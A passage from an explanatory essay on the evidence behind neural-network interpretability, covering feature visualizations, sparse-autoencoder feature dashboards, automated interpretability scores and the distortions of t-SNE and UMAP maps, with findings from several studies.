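Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without the shortcut and tried them on sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers, a newer type of network. The analysis covers 377 participants, who saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active. They either clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active or described it in words. Four general-purpose models scored between 71 and 80 on the clicking task, where chance is 50, while a conventionally trained network of the same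 size scored 86. Performance on standard vision tasks did not predict these scores, although six models are too few to rule out a relationship.

The same study also shows that people can be confident about features they understand poorly. DINOv2, one of the general-purpose models, had the lowest score for clicking and the least agreement among people's descriptions, yet participants were most confident when describing its features. Since everyone saw synthetic images, photographs and heatmaps together, we cannot tell from the study which of them produced the confidence.

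### Do synthetic images take the same path through the network?

A synthetic image can activate a unit strongly and still be a bad guide to how the unit works on photographs, because it might activate the unit in a different way. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) devised a check for this in *Don't trust your eyes*. They followed the example of work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced an output. Some of those maps had failed simple checks.

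They studied units in the last layer of GoogLeNet, where each unit stands for a known class such as "cat". If a synthetic image for the cat unit shows what makes the network recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. For each layer, they ranked the units by activation for each of two images and computed the correlation between the two rankings. They then rescaled the correlations so that 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

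In the first two thirds of the layers, synthetic images scored close to 0. In those layers, a synthetic cat resembled photographs of cats about as little as photographs of airplanes or pizza do. Similarity rose only in the last third.

Some mismatch is harmless, because the earliest layers respond to color and texture, and even a drawing of a cat differs from a photograph in those. The mismatch is more worrying in the middle layers, where units are supposed to respond to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes photographs. The check covers only class units in one network and one way of making the images, and it leaves open whether a unit also responds to the image's pattern when it appears in photographs. But it does show that high activation alone is not enough to conclude that an image explains the unit. The researchers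 also show that someone with access to a model can make these images misleading.

### What the most extreme image leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues asked what a viewer could infer about the unit's activation on any other image if the procedure always found the images with the highest and lowest activations. They assumed that the viewer knows both images and their activation values, and can use any rule to make predictions from them.

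A viewer who always guesses halfway between the lowest and highest activation is never off by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error if the viewer knows only that the unit belongs to a neural network. For any unit and any rule, there is another possible unit with the same two images and the same two values for which the rule errs by at least half the range on some input. According to a companion theorem, the viewer cannot even reliably tell whether the activation on a new image is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

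The two-pixel image shows why. Let a unit's activation be wp + (1 − w)q, where w is between 0 and 1. For every w, the activation is lowest, at 0, when both pixels are black and highest, at 1, when both are white. If p is white and q is black, the activation is w, which could be nearly 0 or nearly 1. The two extreme images are the same in either case, so they don't show which pixel matters more. If there were only one pixel, and the viewer knew that the activation changed linearly with its brightness, the two extremes would be enough to predict the activation at any brightness. This is one of the few cases in which Geirhos and colleagues find that prediction is reliable.

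The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't measure how badly people do with ordinary units. Participants in the experiments did better than chance, which suggests that real units are more regular than the worst case. Viewers can also often use several synthetic images and some photographs. But the theorem does mean that confidence in an interpretation must come from evidence other than the image, such as tests on new inputs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using feature visualization to explore a network and form hypotheses, but advise against using it to confirm them.

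### Images about machine seeing

Scholars who bring visual studies to machine vision call these images "technical metapictures", adapting W. J. T. Mitchell's term for pictures about pictures. On their view, a feature visualization is an illustration of machine seeing that researchers have forced into a form people can read. Unlike a photograph, it is not a trace of what it depicts, because the network does not represent the world visually in any human sense. The noise that appears without a penalty is closer to what the network responds to, and every constraint that makes the image more legible takes it further away.

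This account fits the procedure well, and it explains why the source of an image's clarity needs the most scrutiny when the image is clearest. The images can still be useful. The same scholars visualized the class "fence" and found human figures behind the fences. They then searched the training photographs and found some of people confined behind fences, a bias they might otherwise have missed.

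It is less clear that legibility and faithfulness always conflict, because that depends on what the image is meant to represent. The noisy image better shows which of all possible inputs would activate the unit most. But such noise almost never occurs in photographs, so a constrained image could be a better guide to what the unit responds to in practice.

Improved methods, such as *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), address that second question. *VITAL* adjusts a synthetic image until it produces a range of activations similar to that of real photographs in several layers, instead of maximizing the activation. The photographs come either from a class or from among those that activate a unit strongly. This approach penalizes endlessly repeated eyes or feathers, a common flaw of older methods, because they produce too many high activations. For units inside the network, the method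 gives more weight to activations that another technique identifies as relevant to the unit, to keep grass, for example, out of the image for a unit that responds to animals' ears.

VITAL's images are much easier to read than those from older methods. In one study, 58 participants rated how well images matched a word and how well they matched photographs that strongly activate a unit, and described images in their own words. VITAL did better than the older methods on all three tasks. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognized the intended class in 67 percent of VITAL's images for one network, compared with 13 percent for MACO and 69 percent for real photographs. The network under study assigned 99.9 percent of VITAL's images to the intended class, compared with 29 percent of MACO's.

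That last figure is the best evidence that VITAL's images are also more faithful, because it measures the network's own response. VITAL would probably also do better on a check like the one Geirhos and colleagues used, because it is designed to match activations inside the network. A fair check would therefore have to use layers that the method did not match.

The other results measure how recognizable the images are. An ordinary photograph of a zebra would also be easy to name, and the network would usually classify it correctly, but it would not show whether the unit responds to the stripes, the outline or the savanna behind the animal. Researchers could test whether a VITAL image shows this by giving some people VITAL images and others photographs, then asking both groups to predict the unit's activation on new pictures, such as a striped sofa or a zebra in a parking lot. Görgün and colleagues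 criticize methods that rely on image generators because nobody can tell what came from the network and what from the generator, but a similar doubt applies to their own reference photographs.

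## What does a feature dashboard show, and what does it leave out?

Photographs helped people predict a vision unit's activation better than synthetic images did. Researchers who study language models mostly use the text equivalent of photographs, a feature dashboard that shows real passages on which the feature is active. Dashboards are usually good evidence about a feature's strongest activations. Many show much less about the weaker ones, which can be far more numerous, and almost nothing about passages where the feature should have been active but was not.

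### The panels of a dashboard

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues published dashboards for every feature in 90 dictionaries with *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). The dictionary they discuss most has 4,096 features and comes from a small one-layer language model. Templeton and colleagues used a similar format for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The public website Neuronpedia now hosts dashboards for features of openly available models.

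The top-activating examples are evidence about what the feature means. But Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at these examples, because the other meanings appear at lower activations.

Shading marks the tokens in each example on which the feature is active. It is also evidence of what the feature means, and can be more precise than the label. One of the 2023 features is labeled "Arabic script". An Arabic character often spans two tokens, and the shading shows that this feature is typically active only on the second; a different feature is active on the first.

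An activation histogram shows how often a feature is active at each strength. It can cast doubt on whether a feature is real. In the 4,096-feature dictionary, 292 features were active on fewer than one in a million examples, and Bricken and colleagues think such features are artifacts of training the autoencoder. A plain histogram shows little about what a feature means, but for one feature they colored it to show which tokens were in Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which that feature is active. The share rises from 25 percent where the feature is barely active to 98 percent where its activation is above 5. They could do this because software can recognize Arabic characters. Most features, such as one for text about fantasy games, have no such simple test.

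Samples from lower activation ranges are better evidence about a feature's meaning than top examples, because they can show that a label is wrong. Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to the feature's highest activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. But equal intervals do not contain equal numbers of activations, and the top few may contain hardly any. A 2024 blog post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, suggests printing the percentage of activations in each interval beside it.

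Many dashboards also list the next tokens that the feature makes more or less likely, which gives some evidence about whether the model uses the feature. Researchers compute this list by following the feature's direction through the model's output weights. For the Arabic feature, the tokens it promotes most are Arabic characters and pieces of them. The autoencoder isn't trained on the model's outputs, so this agreement also supports the label. The calculation is a good approximation in a one-layer model, but in a model with more layers, later layers can change the effect. Even in a one-layer model, the feature might be active only where other features make those tokens very unlikely. The 2023 dashboards therefore also include a more direct test, which sets the feature to zero in a real passage. Blue underlines mark the tokens that the model then predicts less well, and red underlines mark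 those it predicts better.

The label on a feature dashboard is a claim about what the feature means. It is not evidence for that claim, because the person or language model that writes it has seen only some of the other panels.

A dashboard doesn't show how much of the model the dictionary covers, because each page describes a single feature. The number of pages doesn't measure coverage either, since many features may rarely or never activate. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 65 percent of the 34 million features were not active on any of 10 million tokens. To estimate coverage, researchers have to test the whole dictionary at once. Bricken and colleagues replaced the activations of the layer they studied with the dictionary's reconstruction and found that the model kept 79 percent of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides.

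### Two figures that top examples cannot give

Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens in a dataset. Its label fits 950 of the 1,000 tokens where it is most active (95 percent) and 2,700 of the other 9,000 (30 percent). The label therefore fits 3,650 tokens, or 36.5 percent. This is its specificity, which statisticians would call precision. If the concept in the label occurs on 20,000 tokens in the dataset, the feature is active on 3,650 of them, so its sensitivity is about 18 percent. A page with the top 20 examples would probably contain 19 or 20 good matches, and a reader could not work out the specificity or sensitivity from it.

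The Golden Gate Bridge feature may be a real case of low specificity. The same blog post estimates, by eye from the published graph, that the label fits only the strongest activations, which make up less than 10 percent of the feature's total. At the median activation, the text is irrelevant to the bridge by the researchers' own rating scale.

One commenter replied that strong activations matter more, because removing them changes the model's predictions more than removing weak ones does, and suggested weighting each activation by its strength. In the example above, suppose that activations in the strongest tenth average 10 and the rest average 1, whether or not the label fits. The total is then 19,000, and tokens that fit the label contribute 12,200 of it, or 64 percent, compared with 36.5 percent without weighting.

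Weighting is reasonable for judging what the feature mainly does to the model's output. It helps less when someone wants to use the feature as an alarm, a use the post discusses for a feature that responds to errors in code. An alarm that went off whenever the example feature was active would be wrong 63.5 percent of the time. If it went off only for the strongest tenth of activations, it would be right 95 percent of the time but would catch only 950 of the 20,000 cases, or less than 5 percent.

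### One neuron, three apparent meanings

Top examples also depend on the dataset searched. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much this can matter. They recorded the final-layer activations of BERT, a 2018 language model, for about 625,000 sentences from four datasets and looked at the sentences that activated each neuron most.

In a dataset of Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have had a clear, consistent interpretation and no reason to doubt it.

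To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were a neuron's top examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets for neurons and only 14 percent of the random selections, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four datasets. Both annotators also found a pattern in 82 percent of the sets of top examples for randomly chosen directions, so finding one in a neuron's top examples was no evidence that the neuron was special.

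Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion partly by geometry. BERT places similar sentences near one another, and each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences farthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbors with something in common, but they will be different neighbors in each dataset. A pattern among the top sentences from one dataset is not enough to establish what the direction means.

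Some of BERT's directions seem to have a more general meaning. The researchers checked whether words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but only about 7 percent in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

This experiment is old, and it used neurons with one activation per sentence. Sparse autoencoder features are active on far fewer inputs, which should make them less prone to the illusion. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the search on several datasets to guard against it. This takes little effort, so there is little reason to skip it.

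### Is the feature active when it should be?

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, use a language model to supply the unbiased texts that a test of sensitivity needs:

1. Collect 15 short passages on which the feature is active, ten from the very top and five from a sample that favors stronger activations.
2. Give them to a language model, without any label, and ask for ten new passages of the same kind.
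3. Run the new passages through the model under study.
4. Compute the fraction on which the feature is active.

If the feature is active on seven of the ten new passages, its sensitivity is 0.7. Because the test does not use the feature's label, a bad label cannot make a good feature look insensitive.

Tian and colleagues applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Most features did well, but some that would look excellent on a dashboard did not. Among 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6 percent) were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 (about 2 percent) on no more than a fifth.

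The language model might have written poor imitations, so the researchers had people compare the new passages with real ones without knowing which were which. The raters judged 79 percent of the passages that had failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of the passages that did activate it. There were only 102 passages, and members of the team did at least some of the rating, but the small gap makes poor imitations an unlikely explanation for the failures.

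Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 in those with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, is inactive when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, is active. Similarly, the Arabic feature was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-", where another feature was active instead. Someone who read only the Arabic feature's dashboard would not know that the other feature exists.

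These averages are probably too favorable. To make the test fair, Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that were often inactive on shortened passages, which removed 79 percent of the features in the million-feature dictionaries. They also measured sensitivity to texts similar to the feature's own examples. If the label is broader than those examples, sensitivity to the label's concept will be lower, and could easily be as low as the 18 percent in the worked example.

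### How a label gets its score

Many dictionaries have too many features for people to check by hand. Researchers therefore have one language model write a label from a feature's examples, and then have a language model use the label to predict where the feature is active in new text. The automated interpretability score measures how good the predictions are. In the simplest version, which Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, use, the model predicts for each passage whether the feature is active:

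score = number of correct predictions / number of passages

If 17 of 20 predictions are correct, the score is 0.85. Four other versions are common:

- **Simulation:** the model predicts the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations.
- **Detection:** the model sorts passages into active and inactive. The score is the chance that it ranks a random active passage above a random inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5.
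- **Fuzzing:** the model judges whether marks in a passage are on the tokens where the feature is active.
- **Purity:** the model rates how well passages match the label, and the score is high if the best matches have the highest activations.

All of these depend on the choice of test passages. Bricken and colleagues point out that if the passages mix top examples with random text, the score for a rare feature mainly measures whether the label separates strong activations from none. The label "bridges" might then score nearly as well as "Golden Gate Bridge", since random text seldom mentions either. Random text also contains few cases where the feature should have been active but was not, which may be why Tian and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.24) between this kind of score and sensitivity.

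van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how far the score of the same feature moves when researchers change something that is not part of the feature. They aimed for about 250 active features per experiment in each of two models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B. They then changed the collection of text, the random draw of examples, the language model that writes the label, or the wording of the label. Their measure of stability is the intraclass correlation:

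ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A value of 1 means each feature keeps its score whatever the researchers change. A value near 0 means the differences between features are just noise. Van der Ben and colleagues regard anything below 0.5 as poor. In each cell, the first figure is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
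|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a label had little effect on any score except fuzzing, so the other scores seem to depend on the label's meaning rather than its wording. A new random draw from the same text changed nearly all the results. For three of the four versions, the ten highest-scoring features from two draws overlapped about as much as chance would predict, or less.

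Some of the low values can occur without a fault in the score. A feature for computer code may be harder to interpret on Wikipedia. The ICC is also low when all the features are about equally good, even if the score measures each of them fairly well. In either case, a ranking of features by score will change with the text, which is a problem for anyone who uses it to pick features. Averages over many features are more stable. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text.

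Even average scores are risky for comparing autoencoders from different papers. The type of autoencoder accounted for at most 11 percent of the variance in scores. That maximum was for detection on Apertus, where the collection of text accounted for 50 percent. If two papers used different text, a reader could easily mistake the effect of the text for a better autoencoder.

A high interpretability score is also weak evidence that the model uses a feature. Wang and colleagues trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and measured how well their features could steer a model's output toward a concept. The rank correlation between an autoencoder's average interpretability score and its steering score was about 0.30. In a random pair of autoencoders, the one with the higher interpretability score therefore steers better about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. When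 the researchers selected the features that most changed the model's next-token predictions, the correlation disappeared. Steering is only indirect evidence of how the model normally uses a feature, but these results are still a good reason not to assume that a well-labeled feature is important.

### Rating dashboards blind

People may rate their own dashboards generously. In 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* reported a test in which one of its authors rated 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were features. The samples came from the whole range of activations. Scores ran up to 14 and reflected the rater's confidence, how well the examples and output words fit the interpretation, and how specific the interpretation was. The median was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, which meant the rater could not form a hypothesis about a typical neuron.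 The main weakness is that there was only one rater, who was also an author.

In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) used a stricter form of blinding to test a new type of autoencoder, which takes less storage because each dictionary vector has only a few nonzero entries. The study drew 25 features from each of three autoencoders, one standard and two of the new type, and matched the groups by how often their features were active. Each dashboard had an anonymous number and 15 top-activating passages. Raters scored its coherence from 1 to 5 and gave it a short label, or said there was no clear concept.

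The standard autoencoder's average rating was 3.59. The new type averaged 3.72 with 200 nonzero entries per vector and 2.83 with seven. The difference between 3.59 and 3.72 is not meaningful. An inventor who knew which dashboards came from the new autoencoder might well have rated the seven-entry group higher. Allowing the answer "no clear concept" was also sensible, since a rater who must supply a label will usually find one. The raters gave this answer for 16 percent of the features in the lowest-scoring group and none in the standard one.

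The raters, however, were two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. Their ratings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.74, but both models could make the same mistakes. They also saw only top examples, and blinding does not correct a biased sample. A better study would combine these precautions with samples from the full range, as in 2023. It would also include sets of random passages, like those Bolukbasi and colleagues used, to measure how often raters find a pattern where there is none.

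Researchers can calculate specificity and sensitivity directly when people have already marked which concepts appear in a dataset. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) do this for vision models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They combine the two figures into F₁, which is twice their product divided by their sum. F₁ would be 0.24 for the feature in the worked example. They also allow several features together to match one concept, because an autoencoder may split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies.

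Klotz and colleagues then test each match on pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. Features matched to stripes should become active on the striped bird. Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to do worse on the image pairs, which suggests that some of their matches were coincidental. They also report that, of the measures they tried, only their own reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. The method can only find concepts that someone thought to annotate, so it cannot replace dashboards for discovering unexpected features.

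### Dashboards as a source of hypotheses

Much of this criticism is less serious if a dashboard is only a place to start. Researchers with thousands of features need a quick way to find the interesting ones, and a page of examples works well for this. It would also be unfair to blame the Anthropic dashboards for what the papers' figures leave out. The figures in the 2024 paper show a few top examples, but readers can click on a feature's number to see a larger random sample of its activations.

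The feature for errors in code is a good example of how to test what a feature represents. Templeton and colleagues first noticed that it was active on a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a short Python program. It could have been a feature for Python, for typing errors or for that particular mistake. It was also active on similar errors in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it was not a general detector of typing errors. It was also active when a program divided by zero, which involves no misspelling.

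They then tested whether the feature affects the model's output. When they raised its activation on a correct program, the model produced an error message. When they pushed it far below zero on a faulty program, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the fault. They did not claim that the feature covers every kind of error in code, and they suspect that many other features represent different kinds.

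## What can be read from a two-dimensional map of features?

A two-dimensional map shows how thousands of features relate to one another and is useful for finding groups that may be worth comparing. It is poor evidence of how far apart the groups are, how tight they are, or whether a feature is an outlier, because the method used to draw the map produces much of the visible pattern.

In most of these maps, each point stands for a feature's dictionary vector. Researchers usually compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The distance between two vectors of length one is √(2 − 2c), where c is their cosine similarity.

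### How t-SNE and UMAP draw a map

Principal component analysis (PCA), the oldest common method, projects points onto the two directions in which they vary most, much as an object casts a shadow. t-SNE and UMAP give up on preserving distances in general and try to keep neighbors together. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, describe a procedure that first builds a graph of neighbors and then lays it out:

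1. For each point, find its k nearest neighbors in the original space.
2. Give each link a weight. The link to the nearest neighbor gets a weight of 1, and the others get less the farther away they are, at a rate that makes the point's weights add up to log₂(k).
3. Combine the two directions of each link. If A's link to B has weight p and B's link to A has weight q, the combined weight is w = p + q − pq.
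4. Place the points on the plane, usually in a rough layout computed from the graph.
5. Pick links at random, heavier ones more often, and pull the two linked points together. After each pull, push one of them away from a few randomly chosen points.
6. Repeat step 5 with smaller and smaller moves.

The pulls and pushes are meant to reduce this loss, summed over all pairs of points:

loss = −Σ [w log v + (1 − w) log(1 − v)]

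Here v is the pair's closeness on the map, near 1 for points that almost touch and near 0 for points far apart. The first term pulls linked points together, and the second pushes unlinked ones apart. A pair with w = 0.9 adds 0.69 to the loss if v is 0.5, and 0.33, the minimum for that pair, if v is 0.9.

t-SNE works in much the same way. It gives every pair of points a closeness p in the original space and a closeness q on the map, then moves the points to reduce Σ p log(p/q). The q values must add up to 1, so bringing one pair closer lowers the values for the others, and this is where the pushing comes from. A setting called perplexity plays roughly the role of UMAP's neighbor count.

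In *On UMAP's true loss function*, Damrich and Hamprecht (2021) worked out the loss that the random pushes in step 5 minimize on average. They found that the pushes are far weaker than UMAP's published formula implies. By their calculation, with 15 neighbors, five pushes per pull and 10,000 points, the push between two unlinked points has a weight of about 0.002 instead of 1.

In one test, UMAP was given 1,000 points from a flat ring that was already two-dimensional, so the ideal result was the same ring. Even though the layout started from the correct answer, UMAP squeezed the band of the ring almost to a line. Similarly, in real data on cells from a worm, one cell type varied in two dimensions under PCA but became a thin thread under UMAP. When the weights were inverted, so that the nearest of the linked neighbors had the weakest links, the map of the worm's cells looked about the same,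 if not better. A UMAP therefore mostly reflects which points are on one another's neighbor lists, and contains little information about how close those neighbors are.

### What the settings change

The neighbor count sets the scale of the structure shown in a UMAP map. Small values bring out fine detail and tend to break the data into many pieces, while large values show broad structure and blur the detail. McInnes and colleagues showed that small values can mislead. They ran UMAP on points drawn uniformly at random from a cube, which have no real structure, and with few neighbors it turned chance variations in density into apparent structure.

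UMAP's minimum distance setting controls how tightly points can pack on the map. McInnes and colleagues call it "essentially aesthetic". A dense clump may therefore reflect only a low value of this setting, rather than features that are nearly identical.

The random seed determines which links the procedure picks, which points it pushes and, if the layout starts at random, where every point begins. UMAP and t-SNE both stop at one of many arrangements that no small move improves, so a different seed can put the same clusters in different places. Starting from a layout computed from the graph makes the result more stable. Kobak and Linderman, cited by Damrich and Hamprecht, attributed UMAP's reputation for better large-scale layouts to this starting point, because t-SNE did about as well when it started in a similar way.

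### Why a plane has too little room

If a thousand unit vectors are all perpendicular to one another, every pair is the same distance apart, √2. A plane can hold at most three points that are all the same distance apart. If a method places the thousand vectors at separate points on a two-dimensional map, the farthest two points will be at least 32 times as far apart as the closest two, no matter how it arranges them. The original distances are all equal, so any differences in distance on the map come from the method.

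Preserving neighbors instead of distances doesn't always help. A point added at the origin is at distance 1 from each of the thousand vectors, which are 1.414 from one another, so it is the nearest neighbor of them all. A two-dimensional map that preserved this would have to place each of the thousand closer to the added point than to any of the others. Only five points can fit around a center in this way, because any two of them have to be more than 60 degrees apart as seen from the center.

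*Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) examines how many dimensions a map needs to preserve which points are neighbors. Its strict standard requires some distance that separates neighbors from non-neighbors, while a looser standard lets the two overlap. Even under the looser standard, nearly all possible patterns of neighbors among n points need a number of dimensions that grows with the logarithm of n. For the strict standard in Euclidean space, the paper cites an older theorem that raises the requirement to at least n/15 dimensions, so 1,500 points would typically need at least 100.

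Real data are more orderly than most possible patterns, which are random. Far fewer dimensions are enough when each point has only a few neighbors or when the points form clusters, though the number still grows with n. These results describe what happens as maps get larger, so they can't be used to judge how bad any particular map is.

### What a t-SNE plot cannot prove

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that clusters on a t-SNE map don't necessarily mean clusters in the data. Earlier theorems had shown that if the data contain sufficiently well-separated clusters, they will appear on the map, but a reader of a published map has to infer in the other direction, from the map to the data.

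They first prove that any clustered dataset has an "impostor" with arbitrarily weak clusters and exactly the same set of possible t-SNE outputs. The proof relies on how t-SNE measures the closeness of two points in the original space. It computes exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is their distance and σ a scale, and divides by the total over all the other points. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies each term by the same factor, exp(−C/2σ²), which the division cancels.

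Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart. Adding 99 to each squared distance changes 1 and 9 to 100 and 108, so the new distances are 10 and about 10.4. The clusters have almost disappeared, but t-SNE produces the same picture. The silhouette score, a common measure of separation, is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is a point's average distance to its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Here it falls from 0.67 to 0.04.

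According to another theorem, any two maps that t-SNE can produce, however different, can come from two datasets whose distances are almost identical, as long as the points are nearly equidistant. Bergam and colleagues changed 200 equidistant points by about 1 percent and got very different maps.

There is also a proven limit on how far t-SNE can separate an outlier. On any finished t-SNE map with many points, the gap between one point and the rest is at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest (or 3.3 units, if the rest is less than one unit wide), no matter how extreme the point is in the data. In practice, the ratio of gap to width seldom exceeded 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, whereas t-SNE mixed them in with the other records. An unusual and possibly dangerous feature may therefore not stand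 out on a t-SNE map.

Conversely, a single badly placed point can hide clusters. When Bergam and colleagues added one point at the mean of 400 others in 2,000 dimensions, two clear clusters vanished from the t-SNE plot. The new point had become the nearest neighbor of most of the others, like the point at the origin above. For a dataset of news articles, it took about 10 percent more points to halve the map's silhouette score.

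The researchers designed the impostors and the added points to produce misleading maps, so the theorems don't show how often ordinary data do the same. The theorems are about t-SNE, but in a few experiments UMAP also drew the impostor much like the original and was unstable on nearly equidistant points, though it was less affected by one added point. Ignoring a constant added to all the squared distances can help, since noise in many dimensions tends to add roughly such a constant. Still, nearly equidistant points are a realistic case for interpretability, because the vectors in a large dictionary tend to be close to perpendicular.

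### The argument over maps of cells

Biologists have debated these maps extensively. In single-cell genomics, researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells and then plot the cells with t-SNE or UMAP. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter criticized this practice in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023). Bergam and colleagues describe the paper as systematic evidence that such maps are highly distorted and often misrepresent both neighborhoods and clusters. Chari and Pachter also built a method that forces the cells into the outline of an elephant, and found that it preserved the original distances between and within cell types about as well as the standard maps did.

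Jan Lause, Philipp Berens and Dmitry Kobak replied in the same journal, *PLOS Computational Biology*, in 2024. They agreed that t-SNE and UMAP don't preserve distances, but argued that the maps shouldn't be judged on that. They measured how many of a cell's original neighbors stay its neighbors on the map, and how well the map keeps cells of the same type together. On these measures, t-SNE and UMAP did much better than the elephant-shaped map.

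The two results are compatible. A map that keeps three of a cell's ten nearest neighbors among 10,000 cells gets the other seven wrong, but still does about 300 times better than chance. The errors are a good reason not to trust the position of an individual cell, while the better-than-chance result explains why groups of cells on these maps so often match known types. Neither set of measurements supports using the distance between two groups to judge how different they are.

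In February 2024, researchers from All of Us, a large health research program in the United States, published a UMAP of participants' genetic data in *Nature*, colored by self-reported race and ethnicity. Critics objected that it made racial groups look like separate genetic clusters. Human genetic variation is largely gradual, and many people have mixed ancestry. UMAP pulls neighbors together and shows little of the distance between groups, so it can turn gradual variation into separate clumps. Even if every data point is correct, the colors then make it easy to treat each clump as a natural category.

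It is hard to say how common such misreadings are. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. They call misinterpretation common and give examples, such as treating the four quarters of a plot as four clusters, but they don't report how many papers made such mistakes. Researchers compared clusters in the maps in 46 of the papers (65 percent) and gave a meaning to regions or axes in 34 (48 percent). Only five papers discussed outliers.

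Most of the maps in those counts used PCA, whose axes and large distances have a definite meaning, so the counts are less alarming than if the maps were all t-SNE or UMAP. It is more worrying that many papers used visible separation between known groups as an informal statistical test, for example to argue that a sensor can tell one kind of honey from another. Papers also often didn't report whether the method's optional settings had been changed, so a reader can't rule out that the researchers chose the settings that gave the most convincing picture.

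### Maps of networks

The best-known map in interpretability is the *Activation Atlas*, which Shan Carter and colleagues published in 2019. They recorded activations from a layer of GoogLeNet for a million images, at one position per image, and used UMAP to lay them out in two dimensions. They then divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and made a synthetic image for each average. The result looks like a landscape in which animals gradually give way to vehicles and buildings.

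The layout affects the images as well as their positions, because it determines which activations are averaged together. If UMAP puts unrelated activations in the same cell, the image shows a mixture that may never occur in the network. The atlas was still a good source of hypotheses, such as that the network associated great white sharks with something resembling a baseball. When the researchers pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a gray whale, the network classified the image as a great white shark, which is evidence for the association that doesn't depend on the map.

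Anthropic's researchers have mapped features rather than activations. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues put features from dictionaries of different sizes on one UMAP to show how a feature in a small dictionary splits into several related ones in a larger one. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues drew the neighborhoods of individual features. The neighborhood of the Golden Gate Bridge feature included features for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors and the 1906 earthquake. The researchers chose these neighbors by cosine similarity in the original space, so distortions in the map can't have affected which features were chosen. Similarity in the original space is much better evidence that related concepts have similar directions than closeness on the map would be.

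In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) mapped features from Gemma 2 2B with UMAP and found that two features for music albums were nearest neighbors in the original space but not on the map. A reader who relied on the map alone could miss that relationship. For comparison, they made a second diagram by covering the points in the original space with overlapping balls, drawing each ball as a node and linking two nodes if their balls shared a point. The two album features were in the same node. The diagrams also differed in their larger structure. In the middle layers, UMAP showed two big clusters, while the ball diagram showed many small ones.

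Unlike distances on a UMAP, the links in a ball diagram have an exact meaning in the original space. If two nodes are linked, at least one feature belongs to both. But the diagram also depends on its settings, especially the size of the balls, so it isn't the one correct version of the map.

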